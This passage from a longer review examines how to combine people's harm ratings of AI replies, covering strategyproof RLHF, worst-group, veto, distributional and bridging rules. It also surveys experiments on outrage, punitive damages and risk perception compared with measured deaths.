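Judgments are *ordinal* if they record only which output is worse, and *cardinal* if they also record by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that developers need cardinal judgments. In their example, one candidate model corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100 points, and another makes stylistic improvements to two other replies, worth 0.2 points each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first is far better. They prove that no training method using only ordinal data can always find the most preferred model. This holds even if all the judgments come from one person, so the problem is separate from disagreement between raters.

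Consistent choices don't necessarily show how strongly people object, because people can agree just as consistently about a spelling mistake as about dangerous health advice. Defenders of ordinal data can argue that a reward model still infers intensity from this consistency, and *ResponseRank* (2025) takes the success of RLHF as a sign that the inference works at least roughly. But Whitfill and Slocum note that most datasets contain only one judgment of each pair, so researchers cannot measure consistency directly.

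To collect cardinal judgments, Whitfill and Slocum asked five people, for more than 25,000 pairs of replies, how much they would pay to replace the worse reply with the better one. The raters reported that naming an amount made each judgment take about 6–10% longer. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinal choices. The first model should have had some advantage, since only it had trained on the kind of data that both had to predict. They also report better results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat ability, but neither test shows that the amounts track harm.

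Critics of cardinal data object that people use scales inconsistently. Money is a familiar unit, but the payments were hypothetical, and mock jurors often award very different sums even when they agree about how bad an act was. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation, so naming large amounts for everything gives no one extra influence. This doesn't stop someone from exaggerating about one output, as camp B does with X.

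Researchers can learn about how strongly raters feel without asking them for a number. If raters split evenly between two replies, one comparison per person cannot distinguish widespread indifference from two camps with strong, opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under some assumptions about how preferences vary. How long people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

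Whether a rule should weight objections by their reported severity probably depends on what raters stand to gain. A paid rater who compares a dosage error with a typo has little reason to exaggerate, and the developer needs to know how much worse the dosage error is. But users who know that their ratings will shape a product have a reason to exaggerate.

### Exaggeration and the rules that resist it

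A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their views. The mean is not strategyproof, as camp B showed by raising its rating of X. Recording only rankings doesn't solve the problem. Under Borda, each of the 35 members of camp B who ranked Y second could take one point from Y by pretending to find it less severe than Z. If 21 of them did this, Y would fall from 155 points to 134, below X's 135, and X would become the worst output even though they had said nothing false about X.

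In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied raters who make ordinary pairwise choices as if they had different preferences. They showed that existing methods for learning from diverse raters are not strategyproof. For one of these methods, they constructed a case in which a single strategic rater makes the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad. The rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care about a feature of the replies that no one cares about.

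Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic voting result. Under the theorem, a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options, and both kinds of rule can produce terrible outcomes for most voters.

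They then propose a method for cases where a model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others:

1. Estimate from each rater's choices how much weight that rater puts on each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Choose the behaviour with the best guaranteed result, given the margins of error.

The method is approximately strategyproof, and the possible gain from misreporting shrinks as each rater judges more pairs. But a median protects against exaggeration by ignoring how far ratings are from the middle, even when extreme ratings are sincere. In the example, X would have a median of 1 even if 49 of the 100 people had rated it 10 because it had injured them.

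Another approach is to let people vote on each choice the model faces and count only which side they take. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that such rules are strategyproof in their model, because overstating a preference doesn't change the vote. Ordinary RLHF is one of these rules if raters choose without error and the training questions match those the model will face. Each question in their model has only two possible replies. In the Borda example, camp B could gain by misreporting its view of Y because Borda uses people's comparisons of Y with Z when it decides between X and Y.

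Counting only sides also has a drawback. According to Wojtowicz and colleagues, an important version of the rule does worst when a small group has a very strong preference and an overwhelming majority has a weak preference the other way, as in the Pell Grant example. They generally did not find this pattern in the four sets of real preferences they examined, on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI replies. But they summarised preferences about AI replies with 15 features, which may be too few to capture a rare and serious harm.

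### Giving minorities more protection

A worst-group rule judges each output by the ratings of the group that objects to it most. MaxMin-RLHF, the best-known training method of this kind, trains the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. In the example, X is the worst output under this rule because camp B's mean rating is 8. The rule detects a harm that the median missed if X is an attack on camp B's religion, but it lets 40 people suppress X if X is an unwelcome fact.

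The result depends on how the developer draws the groups. The five people who rated Z at 10 belong to camp B, whose mean for Z is only 1.25, so the worst-group rule gives their ratings almost no weight. If the developer had known about their kidney disease and treated them as a separate group, Z would have scored 10 and ranked worst. Worst-group rules also give people a reason to exaggerate, and Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

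A less drastic option is a *welfare floor*. Wojtowicz and colleagues choose the model with the highest average welfare among those that keep every person, or every group, at or above a set minimum. They show that this is equivalent to maximising a weighted average that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. Raising the floor to the highest achievable level turns the rule into a worst-group rule. As with MaxMin-RLHF, a person who overstates a loss may get more protection.

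Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a welfare floor on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared AI replies. Under RLHF, and even under the model with the highest average welfare, some people did worse than with a model that chose replies at random. With a floor, nobody fell below the minimum, but average welfare dropped, and it dropped further as the floor rose. A small number of people accounted for most of the drop. The researchers describe people below the floor as harmed, but they measure welfare by how well the model matches a person's preferences. The floor therefore protects someone who dislikes correct answers as much as someone whom wrong answers would injure.

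A veto gives every individual this protection, since one sufficiently severe rating rejects an output. Of the rules in the table, only the veto and the 99th percentile catch Z. But with many raters, mistakes make a veto unworkable. If 100 people each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly vetoing a harmless output, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. Requiring five vetoes would reduce the chance of wrongly rejecting the output to about 0.3% and still catch Z, though only just. Five people could still block an output by agreeing to rate it 10.

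### Learning how far people disagree

Instead of choosing one summary in advance, a reward model can estimate the whole spread of opinion about an output. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning*. In one version, the model gives each output a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that people prefer output a to output b is then

   Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

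where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people's choices about an output are inconsistent in a way that its mean score can't explain, training gives it a larger σ. A second version, called categorical, estimates a probability for each of several possible scores and doesn't assume a normal distribution.

The developer can then judge outputs by the bad end of the distribution instead of the average. The choice of percentile can change which output ranks worst. In the example, X is worst at the 90th percentile of severity, where Z scores 0, but Z is worst at the 99th.

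Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. They combined the two kinds of judgment without labeling them for the reward model. The method detected the mixture. In the normal version, the replies themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

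They then tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to answer a harmful request. For each prompt, the reward models scored one safe and one harmful reply. The jailbreak rate is how often the harmful reply scored higher. The table also includes results for a later method from *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024).

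| Reward model, trained on the combined data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional (normal), average score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Distributional (normal), low percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Distributional (categorical), average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional (categorical), low percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| Pareto-optimal set, average score | 17.6% | 66.1% |
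| Pareto-optimal set, low percentile | 15.0% | 65.7% |

Estimating the distribution did not help by itself. The jailbreak rate rose when the model used the average score and fell only when it used the 1st percentile. A standard model trained on the harmlessness data alone had a much lower jailbreak rate, 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, no better than guessing. The experiment tested only whether reward models ranked pairs of existing replies correctly. Nobody trained a chatbot on the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage of using the 1st percentile would remain after such training.

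Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues object that distributional preference learning describes each output separately and so doesn't track who objects. If two outputs each upset 10% of people, the method doesn't show whether they upset the same people twice or different people. They instead learn a set of complete reward functions, each meant to represent the consistent preferences of some group, without knowing who belongs to which group. They accept that the distinction is unimportant when a developer judges one reply at a time. It matters more over a series of interactions. On the jailbreak test, their low-percentile result was slightly worse than that of the best earlier version. More recently, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) applies risk aversion to training the language model itself, using replies labelled with three levels of harm.

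### Bridging between camps

A bridging rule counts a judgment only to the extent that people who usually disagree share it. With two camps, the strictest version scores each output by the lower of the two camps' mean ratings. It gives X a 1, because camp A barely objects, and ranks Y as the worst output. Camp B can't raise X's score by exaggerating, because that score depends entirely on camp A.

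The best-known bridging rule in use is that of Community Notes, a system on the social network formerly called Twitter. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. The system fits this model to the ratings:

   rating ≈ μ + i_rater + i_note + (f_rater × f_note)

Here μ is the overall mean, i_rater is how generous the rater tends to be, and i_note is how helpful the note is after accounting for the other terms. The factors f place raters and notes on a scale of viewpoints, which the system infers from who agrees with whom, without data on anyone's politics. If a rater's and a note's factors have the same sign, their product is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The system shows a note as helpful only if i_note is high enough, and most proposed notes don't reach that threshold.

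The formula applies to harm ratings if an output replaces the note and severity replaces helpfulness. Suppose camp A's members have a viewpoint factor of −0.4 and camp B's have 0.6, which average to zero over the 100 people. If output X has a factor of 7, the product is −2.8 for camp A and +4.2 for camp B. Subtracting these products from the camps' ratings of 1 and 8 leaves 3.8 for both, which is the mean rating. So this simple version reproduces the mean when everyone rates everything.

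The formula becomes useful when people choose what to rate. If all 40 members of camp B rated X but only 10 members of camp A did, the mean would rise to 6.6. The output term would stay at 3.8, as long as ratings of other outputs showed which camp each person belonged to. Community Notes also penalises large note terms more heavily than large viewpoint factors. When either could explain a rating, the model therefore tends to assign it to viewpoint, which further lowers the scores of divisive items.

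Bridging discards the part of an objection that the rater's viewpoint predicts. This is sensible if camp B dislikes X for partisan reasons. But if X attacks camp B's religion, the seven-point gap between the camps exists because X harms camp B, and the formula treats the gap as a difference of opinion. Bridging also discounts the objections of the five people who objected to Z, because they are too few to form a viewpoint of their own.

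### Typical false alarms and misses

No rule can detect a harm that nobody objects to, such as the flattering advice in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. For other harms, applying several rules to the same ratings can help a developer decide what to investigate. If an output scores badly under the worst-group rule but not under a bridging rule, the developer should check whether it injures one group or merely offends it. If it scores badly only under a veto or an extreme-percentile rule, the developer should first ask the few people who objected what they noticed.

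| Rule | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | A harmless output that a large group dislikes or exaggerates about | Severe harm to a few people |
| Median | A harmless output that mildly annoys most people | Any harm that fewer than half the raters report |
| Borda | A harmless output that most people like slightly less than the alternatives | Severe harm to a minority, when most people prefer the output |
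| Copeland | A harmless output that narrow majorities like slightly less | Severe harm to a minority, even one of 49% |
| Worst group | An accurate output that one group finds unwelcome | Harm to a few people scattered across the groups |
| Veto | An output that one person misread or wants to block | Mild harm to everyone, which nobody rates severely enough to veto |
| Distributional, judged by a low percentile | A harmless output that divides people | Harm to fewer people than the percentile covers |
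| Bridging | An unwelcome truth that both camps dislike | Harm that only one camp suffers or recognises |

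## Laboratory experiments on outrage and severity judgments

Rules for combining objections take each person's rating as given. Psychologists have studied what affects these ratings by changing one detail at a time, such as the seriousness of the injury caused by the same act. This shows what makes disapproval rise or fall, which a developer can't learn by counting complaints.

### The same conduct with different injuries

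The most detailed of these experiments concern punitive damages, which an American court can order a wrongdoer to pay on top of compensation, to punish and deter. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county. Each person judged ten short cases in which a customer was suing a company over an injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and another rated how severely the court should punish the company, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount of punitive damages in dollars.

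Compensation was always $200,000. For four of the cases, the researchers varied the severity of the customer's injury but kept the company's behavior the same. They also varied the size of the company, which made 28 versions in all. To measure agreement, they simulated juries by taking the median answer of 12 randomly drawn people, then correlated one set of jury verdicts with another across the 28 versions.

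| | Outrage rating | Punishment rating | Dollar award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between simulated juries of 12 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Correlation between simulated juries of 30 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Effect of a more serious injury | None | About 0.3 points higher | Average rises from $727,599 to $1,171,251 |
| Effect of a larger company | None | None | Average rises from $526,398 to $1,009,994 |

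A more serious injury did not make the company's behaviour seem more outrageous. It raised punishment ratings slightly, but the ratings varied much more between cases, with averages from about 0.5 to 5.1. It raised dollar awards by about 60%.

This suggests that outrage is poor evidence of how much damage a careless act did. If an assistant gives the same reckless advice to two people and only one is badly hurt, outrage will probably be similar in both cases, so its likelihood ratio for the worse injury is close to 1. Outrage may still help distinguish dangerous from safe behaviour, but the experiment didn't test this because it had no independent measure of how dangerous each company's conduct was. It also compared serious injuries only with milder ones, not with cases where no one was hurt.

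Intentions also affect objections online. In *Moral judgment of objectionable online content*, Vahed, Goanta and colleagues (2024) showed 294 social media users 66 images, each labeled as liked or disliked by the person who posted it. Participants reported almost only the morally negative images, and objected to them more when the poster liked them. The image was the same either way, so any distress from seeing it should have been similar. But a post that approves of violence may encourage it, and participants may have been responding to that danger.

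### Shared ratings and erratic amounts

Sunstein and colleagues found that social groups agreed almost perfectly on how to rank the cases. Average punishment ratings correlated at 0.97 between men and women and at 0.98 between black and white respondents, with similar figures across levels of income and age. Women were slightly harsher overall, by about half a point on outrage.

This consensus is weaker among individual raters. If juries of 12 correlate at 0.87, a standard formula for the reliability of averages implies that two individuals correlate at only about 0.36. The cases also ranged from nearly blameless to appalling, which makes it easier to agree on their order. Sunstein and colleagues warn that people might disagree more about civil rights or environmental cases. Even perfect agreement would show only that people share a standard. If that standard doesn't reflect how badly someone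 was hurt, averaging more ratings will not correct for it.

Dollar awards were erratic even when people agreed about the conduct. For the case with the highest punishment rating, 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. Psychologists call this problem *scaling without a modulus*. A modulus is a reference point that gives the numbers on a scale a common meaning, such as an instruction to rate a particular sound 5 and other sounds in proportion. Without one, one person might rate two sounds 200 and 500 while another rates them 10 and 25. They agree about the ratio but seem to disagree about each sound.

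A bounded scale with a verbal label at each end avoids much of this. Sunstein and colleagues fitted a formula that converts punishment ratings into dollars, and used it to predict the whole sample's median award. In the typical case, juries that named dollar amounts directly had more than twice the error of juries whose punishment ratings went through the formula. So a developer who wants to know how serious people think a reply is may learn more from a 0-to-6 rating than from a sum of money.

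Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to put a price on better replies and rescaled each person's amounts, which deals with part of the problem. But Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argue in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?* that such amounts express attitudes and therefore respond weakly to the quantity at stake (scope insensitivity). A rater might name nearly the same sum for an error that affects a hundred people as for one that affects ten thousand, and rescaling doesn't correct this.

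Ratings also depend on which cases people see together. Everyone in the punitive-damages experiment judged one case alone before seeing the other nine. Comparison tended to move ratings away from the middle of the scale, making serious cases seem more serious and mild ones milder. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) add in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* that people who judge cases in isolation produce patterns of judgments they would reject if they saw them as a whole, largely because they compare each case with others in the same category. For example, a rater might give an insulting reply a 5 for severity because it is bad for an insult, and a reply with a wrong dose a 3 because other medical errors are worse. Rating the two replies side by side could reverse their order.

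### The outrage heuristic

Sunstein (2024) draws these findings together in *The outrage heuristic*. He claims that people use a heuristic, or mental shortcut, to decide how much to punish, going by how outraged they are rather than working out which penalty would deter best.

His evidence includes two experiments on whether people adjust punishment to the chance of catching the wrongdoer. Under the economic theory of deterrence, a company that pays for only half the harm it does should pay double each time, so that it still bears the full cost. The total payment is therefore

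   harm ÷ probability of having to pay

In one experiment, the researchers described the same wrongdoing with different probabilities of detection. People's awards did not change, even when the researchers drew attention to the probability. In the other, most people disapproved when officials raised penalties for wrongs that were hard to detect or lowered them for those that were easy to detect.

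A worse injury raised awards by about 60%, and Sunstein writes that people do care about deterrence, so they don't ignore consequences. But they did ignore the probability of detection, which matters for anyone using objections to find harm. If users notice only one wrong dose in ten, each one they report stands for about ten, but nothing in these experiments suggests that they would object more strongly for that reason. A developer has to estimate the cases users don't notice separately.

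Utilitarians judge punishment by its effects on welfare, and Sunstein says that by this standard, judgments based on outrage lead to "serious and systematic errors." Someone who thinks punishment should express condemnation need not agree, and may see nothing wrong with punishing equally reckless acts equally. But the developer's problem remains even if the raters have made no mistake, because a sincere and consistent judgment of blame still doesn't measure damage.

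### Exxon's funding and the critics

The oil company Exxon paid for the 1997 experiment. Large companies have an interest in limiting punitive damages, and the paper recommends giving juries less control over the amounts. The paper acknowledges the funding and states that Exxon bears no responsibility for the analysis or conclusions.

*Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (Feigenson, 2003) reviews *Punitive Damages* (2002), a book by Sunstein, Hastie and colleagues that collects this and related research. Feigenson does not prejudge the work for being partly sponsored by ExxonMobil, and accepts that the experiments found real differences between jurors' decisions and the standards chosen for comparison, but disputes the book's interpretation of those differences. In one experiment, 84% of participants wanted to punish an airline for not repairing a defect, although the repair would have cost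 more than the accidents it could be expected to prevent. This is an error if the purpose of punitive damages is to deter efficiently. Feigenson objects that the book relies on that purpose and neglects retribution, which is also a purpose of the law.

Researchers also disagree about how erratic real awards are. Theodore Eisenberg and others found that features of a case predict the logarithm of the award fairly well. Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding but reply that defendants pay in dollars, and that a modest error on a logarithmic scale can mean a ruinous difference in dollars. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages*, examined 63 awards of at least $100 million, 95% of them made by juries. The jury awards had no significant correlation with compensatory damages, which are a court's own estimate of the harm. Viscusi also co-wrote the 2002 book. In addition, a sample restricted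 to enormous awards can hide a relationship that exists among ordinary ones. But in more ordinary verdicts from 1996, jury awards were also less closely related to compensatory damages than judges' awards were.

None of these objections undermines the two findings most relevant to harm ratings: outrage stayed the same when the injury got worse, and people agree much more on a bounded scale. Both come from comparisons within the experiment and don't depend on what punitive damages are for. The main reason for caution is that participants read brief summaries, without hearing lawyers' arguments or discussing the case with other jurors.

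### What happens when people discuss a case

Simulated juries pool private opinions without any discussion. To find out how discussion changes a verdict, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, put more than 3,000 people into over 500 mock juries. Each person privately recorded a judgment, and then groups of six had to reach a unanimous one. Some groups rated the punishment from 0 to 8, and others named dollar amounts.

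On the rating scale, discussion moved severe and mild cases further apart. Groups usually settled on a higher rating than their median member had privately chosen when that median was 4 or more, and a lower one when it was below 4. For example, individuals were angry about a defective yacht on which a man nearly drowned, and groups were angrier. Individuals saw a shopper's fall on an escalator that stopped suddenly as more of an accident, and groups were more lenient about it.

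Discussion raised dollar awards in both mild and severe cases. The median award in the yacht case was $450,000 before discussion and $1 million after it. In 27% of cases, the group's award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had privately chosen. The members of one jury started with $200,000, $300,000, $2 million, $10 million, $10 million and $10 million, and they agreed on $15 million. The researchers attribute the increase to a *rhetorical asymmetry*, in which arguments for a higher award persuade more easily than arguments for a lower one. Discussion also made the awards more erratic.

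Moving mild and severe cases apart could be an improvement if the members' first impressions were right, but the experiment had no independent measure of the right punishment to test this. It does show that a severity score agreed in discussion is not comparable with the median of six private scores. The shift was also about as large in groups that began in disagreement as in groups that began in rough agreement, so the final verdict can't be used to tell how divided a group was at the start. A developer who wants raters to discuss difficult replies can keep that information by collecting their private ratings first.

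### Knowing that others condemn

People can influence each other without any discussion. *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions* (Konishi, Oe and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people feel more moral outrage, or anger at a perceived moral violation, when they believe that others also condemn the act.

The researchers first asked 237 Japanese students about violations without an identifiable victim, such as downloading music illegally or attending a wedding in everyday clothes. Students were angrier about acts that they thought more people would condemn, even after adjusting for how widely condemned each act was on average. A later survey of 687 adults found a similar but modest correlation of 0.27 for violations that people had witnessed in real life. These correlations could arise because angry people assume that others share their anger.

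To test for an effect in the other direction, the researchers gave 102 students six violations that had provoked low or medium outrage in the earlier study. They told the students that most previous participants had considered some of these violations "extremely bad" and others "not terribly bad", but instructed them not to conform to these opinions. Believing that others condemned the act still increased outrage and made students more willing to impose a fine. It had no significant effect on disgust, empathy with the violator or willingness to tell the violator about a dropped wallet.

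What others thought of a violation affected outrage far less than what the person had done. It accounted for about 2% of the variation in outrage, compared with 33% for the difference between the low-outrage and medium-outrage violations. But even a small effect makes objections less independent, which lowers the effective number of judgments in a crowd.

Konishi and colleagues suggest that a similar process might help explain online shaming, where a few early critics attract others and become more visible as their numbers grow. They didn't test this, and laboratory experiments generally can't measure how large such an effect becomes on a platform. Participants judged a few cases chosen by the researchers and had no audience. Platform users choose much of what they read, may get likes for expressing outrage, and see posts selected partly on the basis of earlier reactions. Because of these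 differences, an effect found in 102 students can't simply be multiplied by the number of users.

### Categories that widen as harm becomes rarer

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that when examples of a category became rare, people began to include things they had previously left out. If a developer reduces harmful replies, disapproval might therefore fall by less than the harm does.

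In their simplest experiment, 21 people looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. After the first 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants. By the end, these participants were calling some dots blue that they had called not blue at the start. Participants who saw a constant mix did not change how they judged the dots. The effect persisted when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to be consistent and paid them for consistency. It reversed when blue dots became more common.

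Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in judgments closer to harm ratings. As threatening faces became rarer, people judged more of the neutral ones to be threatening. In the last experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies. As unethical proposals became rarer, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. These experiments show that standards shifted, but not which standard was closer to the actual harm, because the faces and proposals were classified using other people's ratings.

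Suppose that of every 1,000 replies, 200 are harmful, 200 are harmless but borderline, and 600 are plainly harmless. Raters flag 95% of the harmful replies, 30% of the borderline ones, and 2% of the plainly harmless ones. The developer then cuts the harmful replies to 50, and plainly harmless ones take their place. The last column of the table shows the result if raters also start flagging 60% of the borderline replies.

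| Per 1,000 replies | Before | After, same standard | After, wider category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Flags | 262 | 123 | 183 |
| Share of flags on harmful replies | 73% | 39% | 26% |

Harm has fallen by 75%, but the number of flags falls by 53% if the raters keep their standard and by only 30% if they widen it. The likelihood ratio of a single flag also falls, from about 11 before the change to about 7 with the wider category, because raters now flag a larger share of harmless replies. The developer may still want a stricter standard once it has dealt with the worst replies, but the flag rate then no longer measures a trend in harm.

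It is uncertain how general the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, report that later studies have found it in several kinds of judgment, but that judgments of body size showed it for women's bodies and not for men's. A promising explanation is that people judge each item by its position among the items they have recently seen. One follow-up supports this explanation, finding that the effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also came to include more extreme examples. Albrecht and Spektor also trained a small neural network on the same kind of changing mix, and it favoured the category that had become more common, the opposite of what people did. FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, an entry on a site where researchers propose replications, lists the 2018 paper as a candidate and asks for collaborators.

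People can also err in the other direction. According to Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), many studies of visual search, in which people look for a target among other objects, have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If raters behave this way when they search long conversations for a rare harmful passage, flags will fall faster than harm does.

A developer can't safely assume either pattern, but can test for both by having raters judge some of the same replies in every round, without telling them which ones are repeated. If raters flag more of the repeated replies than before, their standard has become stricter, and the developer can adjust the trend for this. The repeated replies should include enough harmful ones to keep the overall mix of harmful and harmless replies roughly constant, because people's standards in the experiments stayed stable when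 the mix did.

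## Surveys comparing public concern with measured harm

Most of those experiments had no independent measure of harm. Research on public risks often has one, because health agencies count deaths from smoking, car crashes and tornadoes. Researchers can ask people how much the same hazards concern them and compare the answers with the death counts.

### Sandman's figure of 0.2

The best-known summary of how well concern matches harm comes from Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant. He calls the danger of a risk, typically its death rate, its *hazard*, and everything else that upsets people about it its *outrage*. Outrage in this sense includes dread and distrust as well as moral outrage. In *Responding to Community Outrage*, Sandman (1993) imagines ranking a long list of hazards by how many people they kill each year and again by how upsetting people find them. He puts the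 correlation between the two rankings at about 0.2, so deaths would account for about 4% (0.2 squared) of the variance in how upset people are.

If that is right, concern is very weak evidence of harm. Assuming deadliness and upset follow a normal distribution after suitable rescaling, the more upsetting of two random hazards would be the deadlier one about 57% of the time. Knowing that one hazard upsets people more would therefore multiply the odds that it is the deadlier one by only about 1.3.

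But little visible data supports the figure. Sandman cites no dataset where he introduces it, and he explains that he left out footnotes because tracing the book's ideas to individual sources would be extremely difficult. His 1994 handout *Risk = Hazard + Outrage* extends the figure to illness and ecosystem damage, again without data. He also repeated "about .2" in a radio interview with WNYC Studios.

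The book mentions *Unfinished Business*, a 1987 study in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared environmental problems by their effects and by public concern, but it describes the correlations only as "very low". *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997) reports that the EPA's experts ranked indoor radon, a radioactive gas, near the top of 31 problems, while opinion polls ranked indoor air pollution much lower and put chemical waste and water pollution first. However, the experts' ranking was itself a judgment, so this comparison shows disagreement between two groups, not a gap between concern and counted deaths.

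### The same hazards ranked by risk and by deaths

Studies with published data find a stronger relationship. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked experts and three lay groups to judge the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The lay groups were students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation) and members of the Active Club. Each person ranked the items by risk, gave the least risky a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

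League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, and Active Club members ranked it eighth. The experts judged nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did, but judged X-rays, surgery, swimming and non-nuclear electric power riskier.

Slovic and colleagues found technical estimates of annual American deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' risk ratings correlated with these estimates at 0.92, compared with 0.62 for League members, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for students. The lay correlations are well above Sandman's 0.2, but they leave most of the variance in lay ratings unexplained.

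The gap may exist because lay people don't know what kills people, so the researchers also asked League members and students to estimate the deaths. *Lesson 2 Background Notes*, a teaching handout, reproduces the answers, and some appear below. The lay figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses.

| Hazard | Technical estimate of annual deaths | League members' estimate | Students' estimate |
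|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 150,000 | 6,900 | 2,400 |
| Motor vehicles | 50,000 | 28,000 | 10,500 |
| X-rays | 2,300 | 90 | 40 |
| Commercial aviation | 130 | 280 | 650 |
| Nuclear power | 100 | 20 | 27 |
| Vaccinations | 10 | 65 | 52 |

Both groups ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item on the list but estimated that it killed the fewest people in an average year. Their alarm therefore didn't come from a belief that it was already killing many people.

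The next table compares League members' answers to the two questions with Sandman's figure. It uses rank correlations, which ignore the size of the gaps between hazards, so the correlation for risk is lower than the 0.62 above. The last column rests on the same assumption as the earlier 57%.

| What people judged | Rank correlation with deaths | How often the hazard they rank higher kills more |
|---|---|---|
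| How upsetting the hazard is (Sandman's figure) | 0.2 | 57% |
| How risky it is (League members) | 0.53 | 68% |
| How many people it kills (League members) | 0.87 | 84% |

The choice of question therefore matters as much as the choice of respondents. League members' estimates of deaths tracked the technical figures nearly as well as the experts' risk ratings did. To find out whether a reply is dangerous, a developer would probably learn more by asking raters what is likely to happen to someone who follows it than by asking how bad the reply is.

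Disasters account for part of the difference between the two questions. Slovic and colleagues asked how much deadlier each hazard would be in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000. The government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and put the odds against it at about 2,000,000 to 1 in any year. But an official review concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates. A low death count in ordinary years also does not prove that a rare catastrophe is impossible.

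Some people may also have judged the danger to each participant instead of the total number of deaths, which would help explain why lay people rated mountain climbing and police work as much riskier than the experts did. Mountain climbing killed only about 30 Americans a year, but few Americans climb mountains. Harm ratings of AI replies are ambiguous in the same way, since a rater may be thinking of the harm to one user who follows the advice or the total harm to everyone who receives it.

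### How well people know what kills

People who can rank hazards in roughly the right order may still badly misjudge how many deaths each one causes. League members underestimated deaths from smoking by a factor of more than 20 and overestimated deaths from vaccinations by a factor of more than six. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes the same pattern in estimates for 41 causes of death. People generally knew which causes were the most and least common, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 15 times as many.

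Students and members of the League of Women Voters made similar errors when Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked them which of two causes of death was more frequent. Students chose correctly about 71% of the time and League members about 77%. Both groups tended to find the same pairs hard, as the percentage who answered correctly correlated at 0.93 between the groups across 106 pairs. Adding League members to a panel of students would therefore do little to correct its mistakes.

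News coverage may be a common cause. Two newspapers on opposite US coasts carried over three times as many articles about accidents as about disease. Across all causes of death, the number of deaths the papers reported correlated at about 0.70 with people's estimates, and the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.89 after adjusting for actual deaths. Slovic and colleagues caution that newspapers could also be covering what their readers already consider important.

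The wording of a question can change the answers more than the choice of people does. When researchers asked how many people die for every 100,000 who catch influenza, the average answer was 393. They told another group that 80 million people catch it in a normal year and asked how many die. The average answer was 4,800, or 6 per 100,000. Numerical estimates of harm are therefore more useful for comparing items under the same wording than for measuring how harmful each item is.

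A much larger survey confirms that people know roughly which risks kill the most people. Friedman, in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, had 3,000 Americans compare randomly chosen pairs from a list of 100 life-threatening risks. He scored each risk by the share of comparisons it won, much like the Borda scores that reward models learn. When respondents were asked which risk killed more people, the scores correlated at 0.82 with the logarithm of actual deaths. Respondents got 72% of these comparisons right on average, and their accuracy was unrelated to political party or whether they had a college degree.

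This correlation is high partly because Friedman's list ranged from risks that kill hundreds of thousands of people a year to risks that kill almost no one. People would probably be less accurate at ranking risks of similar size, and raters often have to make similarly close comparisons between two plausible replies to the same question.

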